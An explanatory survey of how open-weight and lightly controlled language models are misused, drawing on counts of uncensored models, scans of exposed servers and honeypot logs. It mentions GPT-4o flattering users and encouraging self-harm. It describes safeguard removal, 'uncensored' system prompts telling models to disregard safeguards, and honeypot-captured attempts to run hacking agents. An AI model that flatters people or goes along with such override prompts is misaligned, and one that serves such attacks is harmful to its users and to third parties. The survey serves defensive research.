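# Misuse of open and lightly controlled language models: the documented cases, how misuse is measured, and what follows for controls

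## What an uncontrolled deployment is and what counts as misuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code in response to typed requests. Most people use one through a company's website or app, where the company can read requests, block some of them and close accounts. Other copies run on private computers, on servers that strangers can access, or on services that check little about their customers. Criminals have used both kinds, and governments and researchers disagree about whether the copies outside anyone's control need tighter rules. The evidence is hard to combine because it consists of downloads, servers, requests, test scores and police complaints, which measure different things.

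### How a model reaches its users

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

A closed model is one that people can reach only through its developer's own service, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The developer can see the requests and refuse them at several points. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual safeguards as layers: training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, filters around the model, and monitoring after release. The developer can also limit how fast a customer uses the service or revoke the account (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).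 It can also withdraw the model. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have undone.

These controls don't stop all misuse. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose guardrails were in place. The developer also sees the request and the answer, but seldom what the customer does next.

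An open-weight model is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run, change and copy it. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead because most of these releases leave out the training code and data.

Many people use open-weight models on someone else's hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call this managed hosting, in which another organisation runs the machines, bears the costs and often charges by the amount of text. Price is one reason to use a host. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost $200,000 or more before the cost of servers. The host, unlike the developer, can see requests, filter them and close accounts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b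 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's services.

Smaller models can run on a user's own computer, without a host. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Once downloaded, it works without an internet connection, and only the user sees the requests. The model's training may still lead it to decline some of them, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training. OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Hosting platforms can delete their own copies of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual users, though a motivated person can find another copy.

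| Route to the user | Who can see the requests | Who or what can refuse them | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer | The developer's filters and the model's training | The developer |
| Open-weight model on a third party's service | The host | The host's filters and the model's training | The host, for its own service only |
| Open-weight model on the user's machine | The user | Only the model's training, while it lasts | Nobody |

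One model can take several of these routes. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, give that company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the full weights. It therefore makes more sense to ask who controls a particular deployment than whether a model is controlled.

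### Uncontrolled and lightly controlled deployments

A running model is an uncontrolled deployment if no one other than its user both monitors its use and can stop that use. If the user counted, every model run on a laptop would be controlled, because the laptop's owner can read the prompts and switch the machine off.

A deployment is uncontrolled if the party that can shut it down does not monitor its use. Suppose someone rents a machine in a data centre and installs an open-weight model on it, which Solaiman and colleagues class as self-hosting. The cloud company can shut the machine down but does not ordinarily read the prompts, so the deployment is uncontrolled. An exposed server is a self-hosted model that strangers can reach over the internet, often without a password. It is also uncontrolled if its owner does not watch who is using it.

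A lightly controlled deployment is a hosted model with weak moderation or weak identity checks, or one reached through stolen or resold access. The operator could monitor use and intervene, but does so poorly or mistakes the account holder for the actual user. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed models and explicitly uncensored ones. The company runs the service and could close accounts, so the deployment is not uncontrolled. It is lightly controlled if the company moderates the uncensored models weakly.

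Some cases are harder to place.

- **A company's private server with its own logs.** The model's developer sees nothing. The company reads the logs and can lock an employee out, so the deployment is controlled, provided that somebody does read them. The answer changes if the company is itself the wrongdoer. A fraud ring may watch its workers' prompts closely and still have no outsider who can intervene. For questions of misuse the ring is the user, and its server is uncontrolled.
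- **An open-weight model sold through a moderated service.** This deployment is controlled, because the host monitors requests and can close accounts. The control is worth less than it would be over a closed model, since a customer whom the host bans can download the same weights and carry on.
- **A closed model reached with a stolen key.** An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer. The provider still sees the thief's requests, its filters still work, and it can cancel the key. But its records show the victim's name, and the thief may have other keys. The deployment is lightly controlled. Theft of the weights themselves would be another matter, since the thief could then run an uncontrolled copy of a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

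An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses a request. 10a Labs use a similar definition, based on deliberate changes to the refusal behaviour in the weights, so switching off an external filter does not make a model uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes models that never had safeguards, such as the first Mistral 7B. The choice of definition affects how many uncensored models a researcher finds. "Uncensored" is also distinct from "uncontrolled", because an unaltered model on a private laptop is uncontrolled even if it still refuses many requests.

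### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, also require a deliberate act, but the act only has to be one that *may* cause harm. They also count attacks on AI systems, though most of those they found resembled researchers' demonstrations more than the work of criminals.

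For judging open and lightly controlled models, it is better to define misuse more narrowly, as a person's deliberate use or attempted use of a model to harm other people. A request made for that purpose is attempted misuse even if the model refuses it. The definition excludes researchers' tests of whether a model would comply.

This definition excludes use that is offensive but lawful. The most common example is sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot, which many services forbid and many people dislike, but which has no victim. It becomes misuse when the material sexualises a child or depicts a real person without consent. Lin and colleagues list four "cybercriminal activities", which are hacking, malicious code, sexual role-play and sexual storytelling. Some of the role-play they found involved children, but the category covers all of it, so any total built on those four will include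 a lot of lawful fiction. Breaking a provider's rules is also a poor test of misuse, because many services forbid role-play that has no victim and some troubling uses are allowed. Marchal and colleagues found, for example, political messages that blur the line between authentic and deceptive but broke no terms of service.

Dual-use requests are harder to classify, because their wording may not show whether they are misuse. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of asking how best to hack a particular network. An intruder might ask this, but so might a security professional looking for weaknesses to repair. The difference is whether the network's owner has given permission, which the prompt may not mention. Models without guardrails also have legitimate users. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, the head of an AI security company said that such models help with cybersecurity research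 and with catching bad actors, and a terrorism researcher said that police might use them to simulate attacks.

Researchers who classify software face the same difficulty. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to uncensored models. It judged 411, a quarter, to be explicitly malicious and called the other 1,232 ambiguous. The ambiguous count would be a bad estimate of either lawful use or misuse. Even the malicious count only measures what programmers built, not whether anyone was harmed.

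A model may cause harm without any ill intent from the user, for example by inventing a medical fact or, as some parents have alleged of chatbots, encouraging a distressed person to self-harm. These are malfunctions. In misuse, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may work exactly as that user wishes. Better reliability therefore reduces malfunctions but does little to prevent misuse, and may make the model more useful to a criminal.

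### From an available model to a harm

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires the capabilities, misuses them, and causes harm, and others respond. Dividing the early part further gives five links: a model is available, someone makes a harmful request, the model complies, the person acts on the answer, and harm follows. Availability and test results show what could happen, while real requests and acts are attempts, and only the last link is harm.

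A rough formula shows how the links combine:

*H = R × c × a × s*

The number of harms is *H* = *R* × *c* × *a* × *s*, where *R* is the number of harmful requests, *c* is the compliance rate (the share of those requests that the model carries out), *a* is the average number of acts that follow from each answer, and *s* is the share of acts that do harm. With 10,000 requests, a compliance rate of 90 percent, one act for every hundred answers and 5 percent of acts doing harm, *H* is 4.5. If each answer instead became a template for a hundred emails, *a* would be 100 and *H* would be 45,000, with the other factors unchanged. In practice, a change in one factor can affect the others, since a user whom one model refuses may try another. *H* also includes harm that would have happened without the model, so it does not measure how much harm the model added.

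Phishing is a good worked example because people have counted something at every step. In a phishing message, the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts to get them to click a link, pay money or give away a password.

Casper and colleagues reported more than three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, a model that can write emails. This figure indicates how widely available the model is, but it doesn't measure how many copies are run or how many people ask the model for a phishing message.

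*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) covers the middle links with an experiment that put 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four, including DeepSeek's, were each at least 70 percent susceptible to one or more of the four styles of request.

They then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11 percent of the volunteers and about 4.5 percent of the emails. Click rates did not track compliance rates. DeepSeek's emails drew no clicks in 40, Claude's drew one in 22, and Meta's drew eight in 91. These numbers are too small to rank the models by persuasiveness, because DeepSeek's true click rate could still be almost 9 percent, about the same as Meta's observed rate. But they are enough to show that compliance rates cannot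 be used in place of a count of victims.

The experiment does not show how many people who obtain such a text go on to use it, because the researchers sent the emails themselves. Nobody lost money, because the link led to a page explaining the study. The volunteers knew they were taking part in research on emails, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more careful than usual. The study had no comparison group with emails written by people, so it cannot show uplift, meaning what the model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond other available means. The compliance tests ran through APIs, where a provider could have been monitoring them.

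Complaints from victims come at the far end of the chain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing in 2025, more than for any other type of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). But phishing is not in the center's top ten crimes by money lost. Investment fraud ranks first, with $8.6 billion lost across 72,984 complaints. This may be partly because a phishing email often leads to a fraud that victims report as a different crime.

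Few of these complaints mention AI. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that 22,364 complaints across all types of crime did so, about 2 percent of the year's total, with losses of more than $893 million. Victims may not know that a model wrote the message they received, so the true number of cases involving AI could be higher. A mention of AI also doesn't establish which model the fraudster used, whether it was open or closed, or whether the fraud would have worked without it.

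## Counting models with their safeguards removed

Of the steps between a model and a harm, availability is the easiest to count, because most uncensored models are on public websites. The largest of these sites is Hugging Face, where developers publish models for anyone to download. Each model normally has its own page, or repository, with its files and a description. Researchers' totals for uncensored models on the site range from about 3,500 to almost 12,000, mostly because they counted different things.

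### How researchers find the models

Testing every model is impractical. Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face already hosted 700,000 language models in June 2024 and that installing one takes at least ten minutes. Installing them all on a single machine would take more than 13 years, before any testing. Researchers therefore rely on names, tags and descriptions.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched model repositories for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". Removing image generators and other models that don't write text left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. The search misses models whose makers don't advertise that they removed the safeguards, and it includes role-play models that may still have theirs.

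Lin and colleagues wanted to identify uncensored models even when their pages say little about safeguards. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly through keyword searches, along with the datasets behind them, and built a graph linking each model or dataset to those it derives from. From the descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as having safeguards, and they labelled 171 datasets in a similar way. They trained a neural network on these examples to label the remaining models and datasets, using each one's description and those of its neighbours in the graph. A model with an uninformative page could still get the "uncensored" label if it derived from an uncensored model and a harmful dataset. The network gave that label to 11,598 models, 68 percent of the candidates.

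10a Labs used a longer list of search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort them, and it rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026. They consist of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets.

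Press reports tend to give the number of search results. The NPR story that Michigan Public carried in May 2026 reported over 6,000 listings, up from about 600 in 2024. That count includes only models listed under the name of one removal method, though that method is now the most common on the site.

| Source | Latest data | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Keywords, then links between models and datasets | 11,598 models, including 8,647 compressed copies |
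| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 repositories, 47.5% of them marked as compressed |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Name of one removal method | Over 6,000 listings |

### Why the totals differ

Compressed copies account for most of the gap. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model needs less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. It is routine for all kinds of open-weight models, and uploaders often publish several compressed versions of the same model. Without compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls from 11,598 to 2,951. The comparable figure from 10a Labs is 4,018, counting both originals and merges.

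Similar totals may also cover different models. 10a Labs' originals and compressed copies total 11,635, only 37 more than Lin and colleagues found. But about 1,500 of the originals appeared after October 2025, months after Lin and colleagues finished collecting, and 10a Labs excluded everything published before 2024.

Counting base models affects the download figures more than the number of models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained further to follow instructions or refuse requests. Lin and colleagues also count models that never had safeguards, so the most downloaded model on their list is a base model, the first Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, with almost 20 million downloads. The paper's claim that one uncensored model has had over 19 million installs refers to this model. Many of those downloads probably came from developers who wanted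 a starting point for their own models.

Mistral 7B is one of several models in Lin and colleagues' count that are developers' own releases, not versions that someone else stripped of safeguards. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. Seven original releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these. Leaving out those seven would hardly change the number of uncensored models but would cut the downloads by 40 percent. Sokhansanj, whose keywords mostly match altered models, recorded 43.1 million downloads.

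Keyword searches have the opposite weakness, since they miss models that nobody has labelled clearly. When Lin and colleagues tried keyword matching on the models they had already labelled, it classified 74 percent correctly, compared with almost 99 percent for the graph method. The test probably overstates the graph method's accuracy, because the labelled models had descriptions that made their status clear. Hugging Face's own labels would give a much lower count, since the site had marked only 1,916 of the 11,598 models as not suitable for all audiences.

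### How many labels are wrong

A classifier's precision is the share of the models it labels uncensored that really are, and its recall is the share of all uncensored models that it finds.

Lin and colleagues checked precision by putting 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models from their list. They confirmed all 84 as uncensored, although the models still refused some requests. A perfect score on 84 models leaves room for some false labels among the other 11,514. If a share *p* of the labels is false, the chance that 84 randomly chosen models include no false label is

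*(1 − p)⁸⁴*

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.5 percent. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the sample size and gives almost the same answer, 3/84 or 3.6 percent. That is the upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence, or about 410 false labels in the full list.

The calculation assumes a simple random sample, but Lin and colleagues picked 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the models from which those 48 derived. Compressed copies made up a quarter of the initial sample but three quarters of the full list. Even 12 correct labels out of 12 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22 percent among compressed copies. The real rate is probably much lower, because compression rarely changes whether a model refuses, so a copy's label is usually right if its parent's is.

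None of this measures recall. Lin and colleagues also tested 22 models they had labelled as having safeguards, but these were parents of the sampled models, not a random selection from the 5,506 in that group. Roughly 680,000 other models never entered the graph, and they are a much larger source of uncertainty. If 1 percent of them were uncensored, the search would have missed about 6,800. Lin and colleagues reasonably call their total a lower bound, though this holds only under their own broad definition.

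There is less evidence that 10a Labs' figures are accurate. GPT-5 classified each repository once, nobody compared its answers with human judgements, and 10a Labs measured neither precision nor recall. If precision were 95 percent, about 620 of the 12,360 repositories would be wrongly included, and at 80 percent almost 2,500 would be. GPT-5 also separated originals from copies in the same pass, so errors there would affect the reported average of 2.4 compressed copies per original.

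Sokhansanj tested 20 of the 8,608 repositories and found that the models in them carried out most harmful requests. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 to cover the main model families and sizes, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the rest.

### Growth in models and applications

All the sources show growth. In *IA sans censure*, Guézennec (2026) found 8,159 listings in September 2026 using the same keyword that produced NPR's figure of over 6,000. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July under three labels, including that keyword. The searches evidently worked differently, so the numbers should not be read as a monthly series.

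10a Labs produced a better measure by separating originals from copies and dating each one by when it appeared. It found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months to October 2025 and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months. The jump followed the release of a program that automates the removal of safeguards, which previously took some expertise. The number of accounts that had published an original then rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

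The program accounted for slightly more than half of the new originals. The rest still came to about 150 a month, well above the earlier average, so the program may not explain the whole increase. Part of the rise could also come from the method, because the count omits models that disappeared before 10a Labs collected its data, and older models had more time to disappear. Still, the timing fits Sokhansanj's data, which showed growth slowing in mid-2025, before the program came out.

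On GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, 10a Labs found about 30 new applications a month built around uncensored models in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the jump in new models. 10a Labs links this acceleration to the growth of a registry that lets a programmer install a ready-to-run model with a single command. The registry appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the 1,643 applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in the instructions for 14 percent. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of uncensored models, which the registry offers by default.

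10a Labs conclude that the number of applications depends more on ease of installation than on the number of models available. That is plausible, since a programmer needs only one suitable model. But the evidence is a match in timing, and applications built on ordinary models may have increased just as quickly over the same months, for instance because AI made code easier to write. It is also too early to rule out an effect from the surge in models, because programmers may need months to build on them and the data end in March 2026.

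Many of the altered models are small, so growth in their number does not necessarily mean that they are becoming more dangerous. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. People mostly alter models that are already popular. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1 percent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's widely used Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the increase to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models.

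### A few accounts make most of the copies

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts make most of the compressed copies. According to 10a Labs, 61 percent of the accounts that published originals published only one. Three accounts produced 52 percent of all 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest alone produced 36 percent. Only 24 percent of those who make originals also redistribute models.

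Some original models are also copied more than others. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 models, more than nine per model, compared with the average of 2.4. If that account's pages disappeared, most of its models would probably remain available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other platforms.

Sokhansanj found that downloads were similarly concentrated, with five accounts receiving 60.6 percent and twenty receiving 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 60 percent for the top 5 percent of accounts, apparently by mistake, and 10a Labs cite it as a share of models instead of downloads.

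10a Labs call redistribution the narrowest point in the supply, since a change at a few accounts would affect a large share of copies. But others could take over the three accounts' work, because compression is a standard procedure. An account can also make many copies without setting out to spread uncensored models. One of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and 10a Labs describe its uncensored ones as incidental. The concentration of copying therefore doesn't establish whether removal by hosting platforms would reduce misuse.

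### What the models and applications are for

Lin and colleagues sorted the models by purpose, using the descriptions that developers often provide. The largest category was general uncensored content, with 5,056 models, followed by sexual role-play with 3,446. Another 807 models were for unrestricted coding, and 413, less than 4 percent of the total, were for offensive cybersecurity. A model can fall into several categories. The labels give some indication of demand, but a general-purpose model can also write malicious code.

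Applications give a clearer idea of purpose because developers build them for particular tasks. Lin and colleagues began with 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI. They narrowed these to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text and identified the underlying models for 65. Of these 65, 52 used at least one uncensored model. Sexual role-play was available on 37 of the 52, and help with hacking or malicious code on 10. But 71 percent of the 52 also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o, so misuse of one of these services may not involve an open-weight model.

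The two teams disagree about what share of the applications on GitHub are malicious. 10a Labs' figure is 25 percent. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 applications by hand, and the reviewers judged 14 of them, or 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the others were private tools with benign purposes. At a rate of 6 percent, 10a Labs' collection would contain about 100 malicious applications instead of 411.

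The difference is too large to be chance. The teams searched at different times, used different search terms and defined malice differently. 10a Labs includes tools designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and tools made to produce content that safeguards would block. Its collection has 257 cybersecurity tools but only nine dedicated malware generators. Much of the total therefore depends on how GPT-5 classified tools that either an intruder or a professional tester could use, and no human reviewer has checked those classifications.

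Most of these applications also seem to have attracted little interest. GitHub users can star a project to save it or show approval. The 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. Stars are a weak indicator of use, but the low average suggests that many of the applications were personal projects.

Criminal forums provide more direct evidence of intent. Lin and colleagues searched three of them for the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings, of which only 32 concerned such models. Of these, 20 advertised applications and 12 offered advice on building one. The search would have missed sellers who did not name their model, so the true number of listings could be much higher. An advertisement shows that someone hoped to sell a service, but not how many people bought it or what they did with it.

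### Why a download is not a use

Downloads appear to be a closer measure of actual use than the number of models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, while a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts downloads of about 1,500 leading open models at over 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. Sokhansanj's total is about 1.4 percent of that, although the periods differ and 837 of the uncensored repositories had no download figures.

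Counting models can give a quite different picture from counting downloads. Compressed copies made up 47.5 percent of the repositories Sokhansanj counted but only 10.1 percent of the downloads. Across Hugging Face as a whole, they account for about 4 percent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Sokhansanj infers that people mostly prefer uncompressed models. But Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other registries, including the one mentioned by 43 percent of the applications 10a Labs examined, so compressed copies could be more popular than they appear.

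Hugging Face's method of counting downloads is another problem. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, often small configuration files, including requests that only check a file's details without fetching it. If someone copies a whole repository containing several compressed versions of a model, each version may count separately. Hugging Face also states that it does not adjust its figures for repeat downloads by the same user.

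A company that downloads the model to a new cloud machine every hour would add about 720 downloads in a month. Download counts can also understate how many people use a model, because people can pass it on without using Hugging Face, and one copy on a server can answer requests from many customers. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on two uncensored models. Its operator could have served all of them after downloading each model once.

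The counts of models and copies measure supply, and the descriptions of models and applications indicate what their makers intended. A download doesn't show that anyone used the model. Researchers need records of requests to learn what people ask the models to do.

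## Exposed servers and stolen access

Internet scans reflect actual use more closely than download counts, because they find software that someone has installed and left running. But scans don't record requests, so security companies also set up honeypots, decoy servers that log what intruders do. Most evidence about stolen access to closed models comes from companies that investigated a theft.

### How strangers reach a self-hosted model

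Most of this research concerns Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, reports that Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner who wants to use the model from another device can change one setting, but the program may then answer anyone on the internet. Zenity Labs, which runs honeypots, notes that Ollama has no password check of its own, so the owner has to add one. Many exposed servers are on rented machines, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that many hosting providers publish tutorials on setting up a model.

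Some exposed machines run a gateway, a program that passes requests to several paid AI services using the owner's API keys. Zenity Labs describes one popular gateway that accepts outside connections by default and checks callers for a key only if the owner has set one. A stranger who finds an open gateway can use closed models at the owner's expense. Like access through a stolen key, this is a lightly controlled deployment.

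To find such machines, a scanner contacts one internet address after another and checks whether the reply looks like Ollama's. It can then request a list of models and send a test question. These steps are necessary because an open connection doesn't prove that a model is there. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of routers and similar devices, confirmed an exposed server only with evidence of both the program and a model.

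Intruders can find exposed servers without running their own scans, because several search engines list internet-connected devices. According to Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, one such search engine found a new decoy server within three hours, and the first probing requests arrived about an hour later.

### How many servers are exposed

SentinelOne and Censys scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries, with 7.23 million sightings in total. Many soon disappeared. The researchers saw 36 percent of the machines only once, and these accounted for less than 1 percent of the sightings. They saw 13 percent, roughly 23,000 machines, more than 100 times each, and these accounted for almost 76 percent of the sightings.

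The figure of 175,108 is therefore a running total, much larger than the number of servers open on any given day. Dividing the observations by the number of days gives about 24,700 a day, which is roughly how many servers were exposed at a time if the scans recorded each reachable server about once a day. This is consistent with Censys' count of 21,100 on a single day in September 2025, and with an estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for 11 May 2026 by longform.social, a self-published analysis. The running total may also count some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change address.

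Many of the hosts that Censys counted were probably honeypots, or decoy servers. Over half of the 21,100 were on one Amazon network, and more than 70 percent of the hosts there offered at least 49 services, a common sign of a honeypot. At Hetzner, a large hosting company, no host offered more than 26. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. SentinelOne doesn't describe a similar filter, so its total may include many decoys.

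Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining servers, and about 1,500 servers answered at least one. Cisco, the network equipment company, used a device search engine to look for exposed servers and found 1,139, of which 214 had a model that answered. Cisco's total is much lower than Censys's partly because it covers only servers the search engine had already listed, mainly on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens). Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports.

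| Source | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| SentinelOne | 293 days | Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts that answered a question | About 1,500 |
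| Cisco | One search | Hosts in a device search engine | 1,139 |
| Cisco | One search | Hosts with a model that answered | 214 |

In each survey, fewer than one in five servers answered. Cisco found that the rest of the servers it surveyed had no model loaded, although a stranger might be able to install one. Reliable servers are the most useful to an intruder, and SentinelOne identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 percent of the time on average.

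Most of the running models in Censys' data were small, with 87 percent taking up 10 gigabytes or less. Intruders looking for the strongest models would therefore do better with an open gateway or a stolen key.

Just over 48 percent of SentinelOne's hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model issue commands to other software, such as searching files or running code. SentinelOne considers unprotected servers with tools the most serious risk, because a stranger could use one to take actions as well as generate text. But advertising tool calling means only that the model can issue commands. A separate program has to carry them out, and the scans don't show how many hosts had one connected.

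It is often unclear who could shut these servers down. SentinelOne traced 56 percent of them to telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and a home computer, unlike a rented machine, has no cloud company that can switch it off. SentinelOne could not classify another 19 percent.

### What the misuse figures can support

Some servers expose their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. SentinelOne found that at least 201 of the 175,108 hosts (0.11 percent) had a standard "uncensored" prompt telling the model to disregard its safeguards. This is good evidence that some owners deliberately set up unrestricted models on machines that strangers could reach. The figure is only a lower bound, as SentinelOne rightly says, because the researchers could read only some of the prompts and the count misses owners who installed an uncensored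 model, which needs no special instructions.

Reuters reported a much higher number from the same research. According to its story, which Carrier Management carried, the researchers could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models, and they judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harm. The share of all models with instructions known to be of this kind is a quarter of 7.5 percent, or about 1.9 percent. The full share depends on the models whose instructions the researchers could not read:

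*share of all models = 0.25 × 7.5% + 0.75 × u*

Here *u* is the share of unreadable instructions that are potentially harmful. If *u* is zero, the total is 1.9 percent. If the unreadable instructions are potentially harmful at the same rate as the readable ones, the total is 7.5 percent, and if *u* is 20 percent, it is about 17 percent. The study gives no basis for choosing between these values, so the 7.5 percent figure should be applied only to the readable instructions.

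The 201 hosts and the 7.5 percent are also hard to compare, because the first is a count of machines and the second is a share of models, and a host had three or four models in the average observation. The 7.5 percent also covers a wider range of content, from fraud and child sexual abuse material to hate speech and gore, and a prompt that permits gore could belong to someone writing horror fiction.

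Neither figure is a misuse rate, because the researchers read owners' settings, not users' requests. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people are using this spare capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". His claim is plausible, but the scans didn't measure it. An ordinary system prompt doesn't make an exposed server safe, since an intruder can send different instructions with each request.

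### What honeypots record

A honeypot imitates an exposed server and logs each visitor's address and requests. It doesn't need to run a model. Kaspersky describes one that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It imitated a powerful AI server and drew its replies from 500 saved answers.

Honeypots are especially informative about AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Zenity Labs explains that the intruder's software resends the agent's instructions, tools and conversation with every request, so the honeypot's operator can often read the whole plan. A trivial test question suggests scanning, while an ordinary task such as summarising a document suggests someone wants free computing power. Instructions to break into a named website are an attempted attack on a third party.

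Most of the traffic to exposed model servers is scanning. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers 91,403 sessions on its decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 percent, in eleven days. Their messages included "hi" and a question about how many states there are in the United States. Both addresses had a history of attacks on other software, which is partly why GreyNoise concludes that a professional attacker was building a list of usable servers. It thinks security researchers were probably behind another campaign in the same data.

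*How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports the same question in other honeypot logs and suggests that the senders wanted to find open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) counts 35,000 sessions from December 2025 and January 2026. The address range it links to the campaign includes one of the two addresses GreyNoise reported, so both companies may have seen the same operation. Adding their totals would not give a count of separate attacks.

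Free use is less common in the logs. Kaspersky's example received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23 percent of them aimed at AI services. The final week included 175 attempts to use the model, or about one for every 150 requests if traffic was steady over the month. One visitor wanted an erotic novel, and another wanted help with technical documentation for a microprocessor. Someone else asked the model to organise social media posts about new software vulnerabilities, which could help either an attacker or a defender.

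These visitors took computing power without permission, but most of their requests would not have harmed anyone but the server's owner. The owner loses computing power whatever they ask the model to do, so it makes sense to count that theft separately from harm done with a model's answers.

Many recorded attacks don't use the model's answers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* mainly describes intruders who broke into servers to steal API keys or mine cryptocurrency. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, of which about 3,600 targeted two flaws in gateway software. These attacks on AI systems would be a problem even if the models refused every harmful request.

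### Attempts to attack other people

Honeypots have also caught people trying to use exposed models for hacking. Zenity Labs describes three operators from spring 2026. The first sent a decoy the instructions for an autonomous hacking agent, directed it at a real French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. The second supplied descriptions of 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third tested instructions meant to discourage refusals, apparently for analysing websites' code, but sent only greetings and other test messages.

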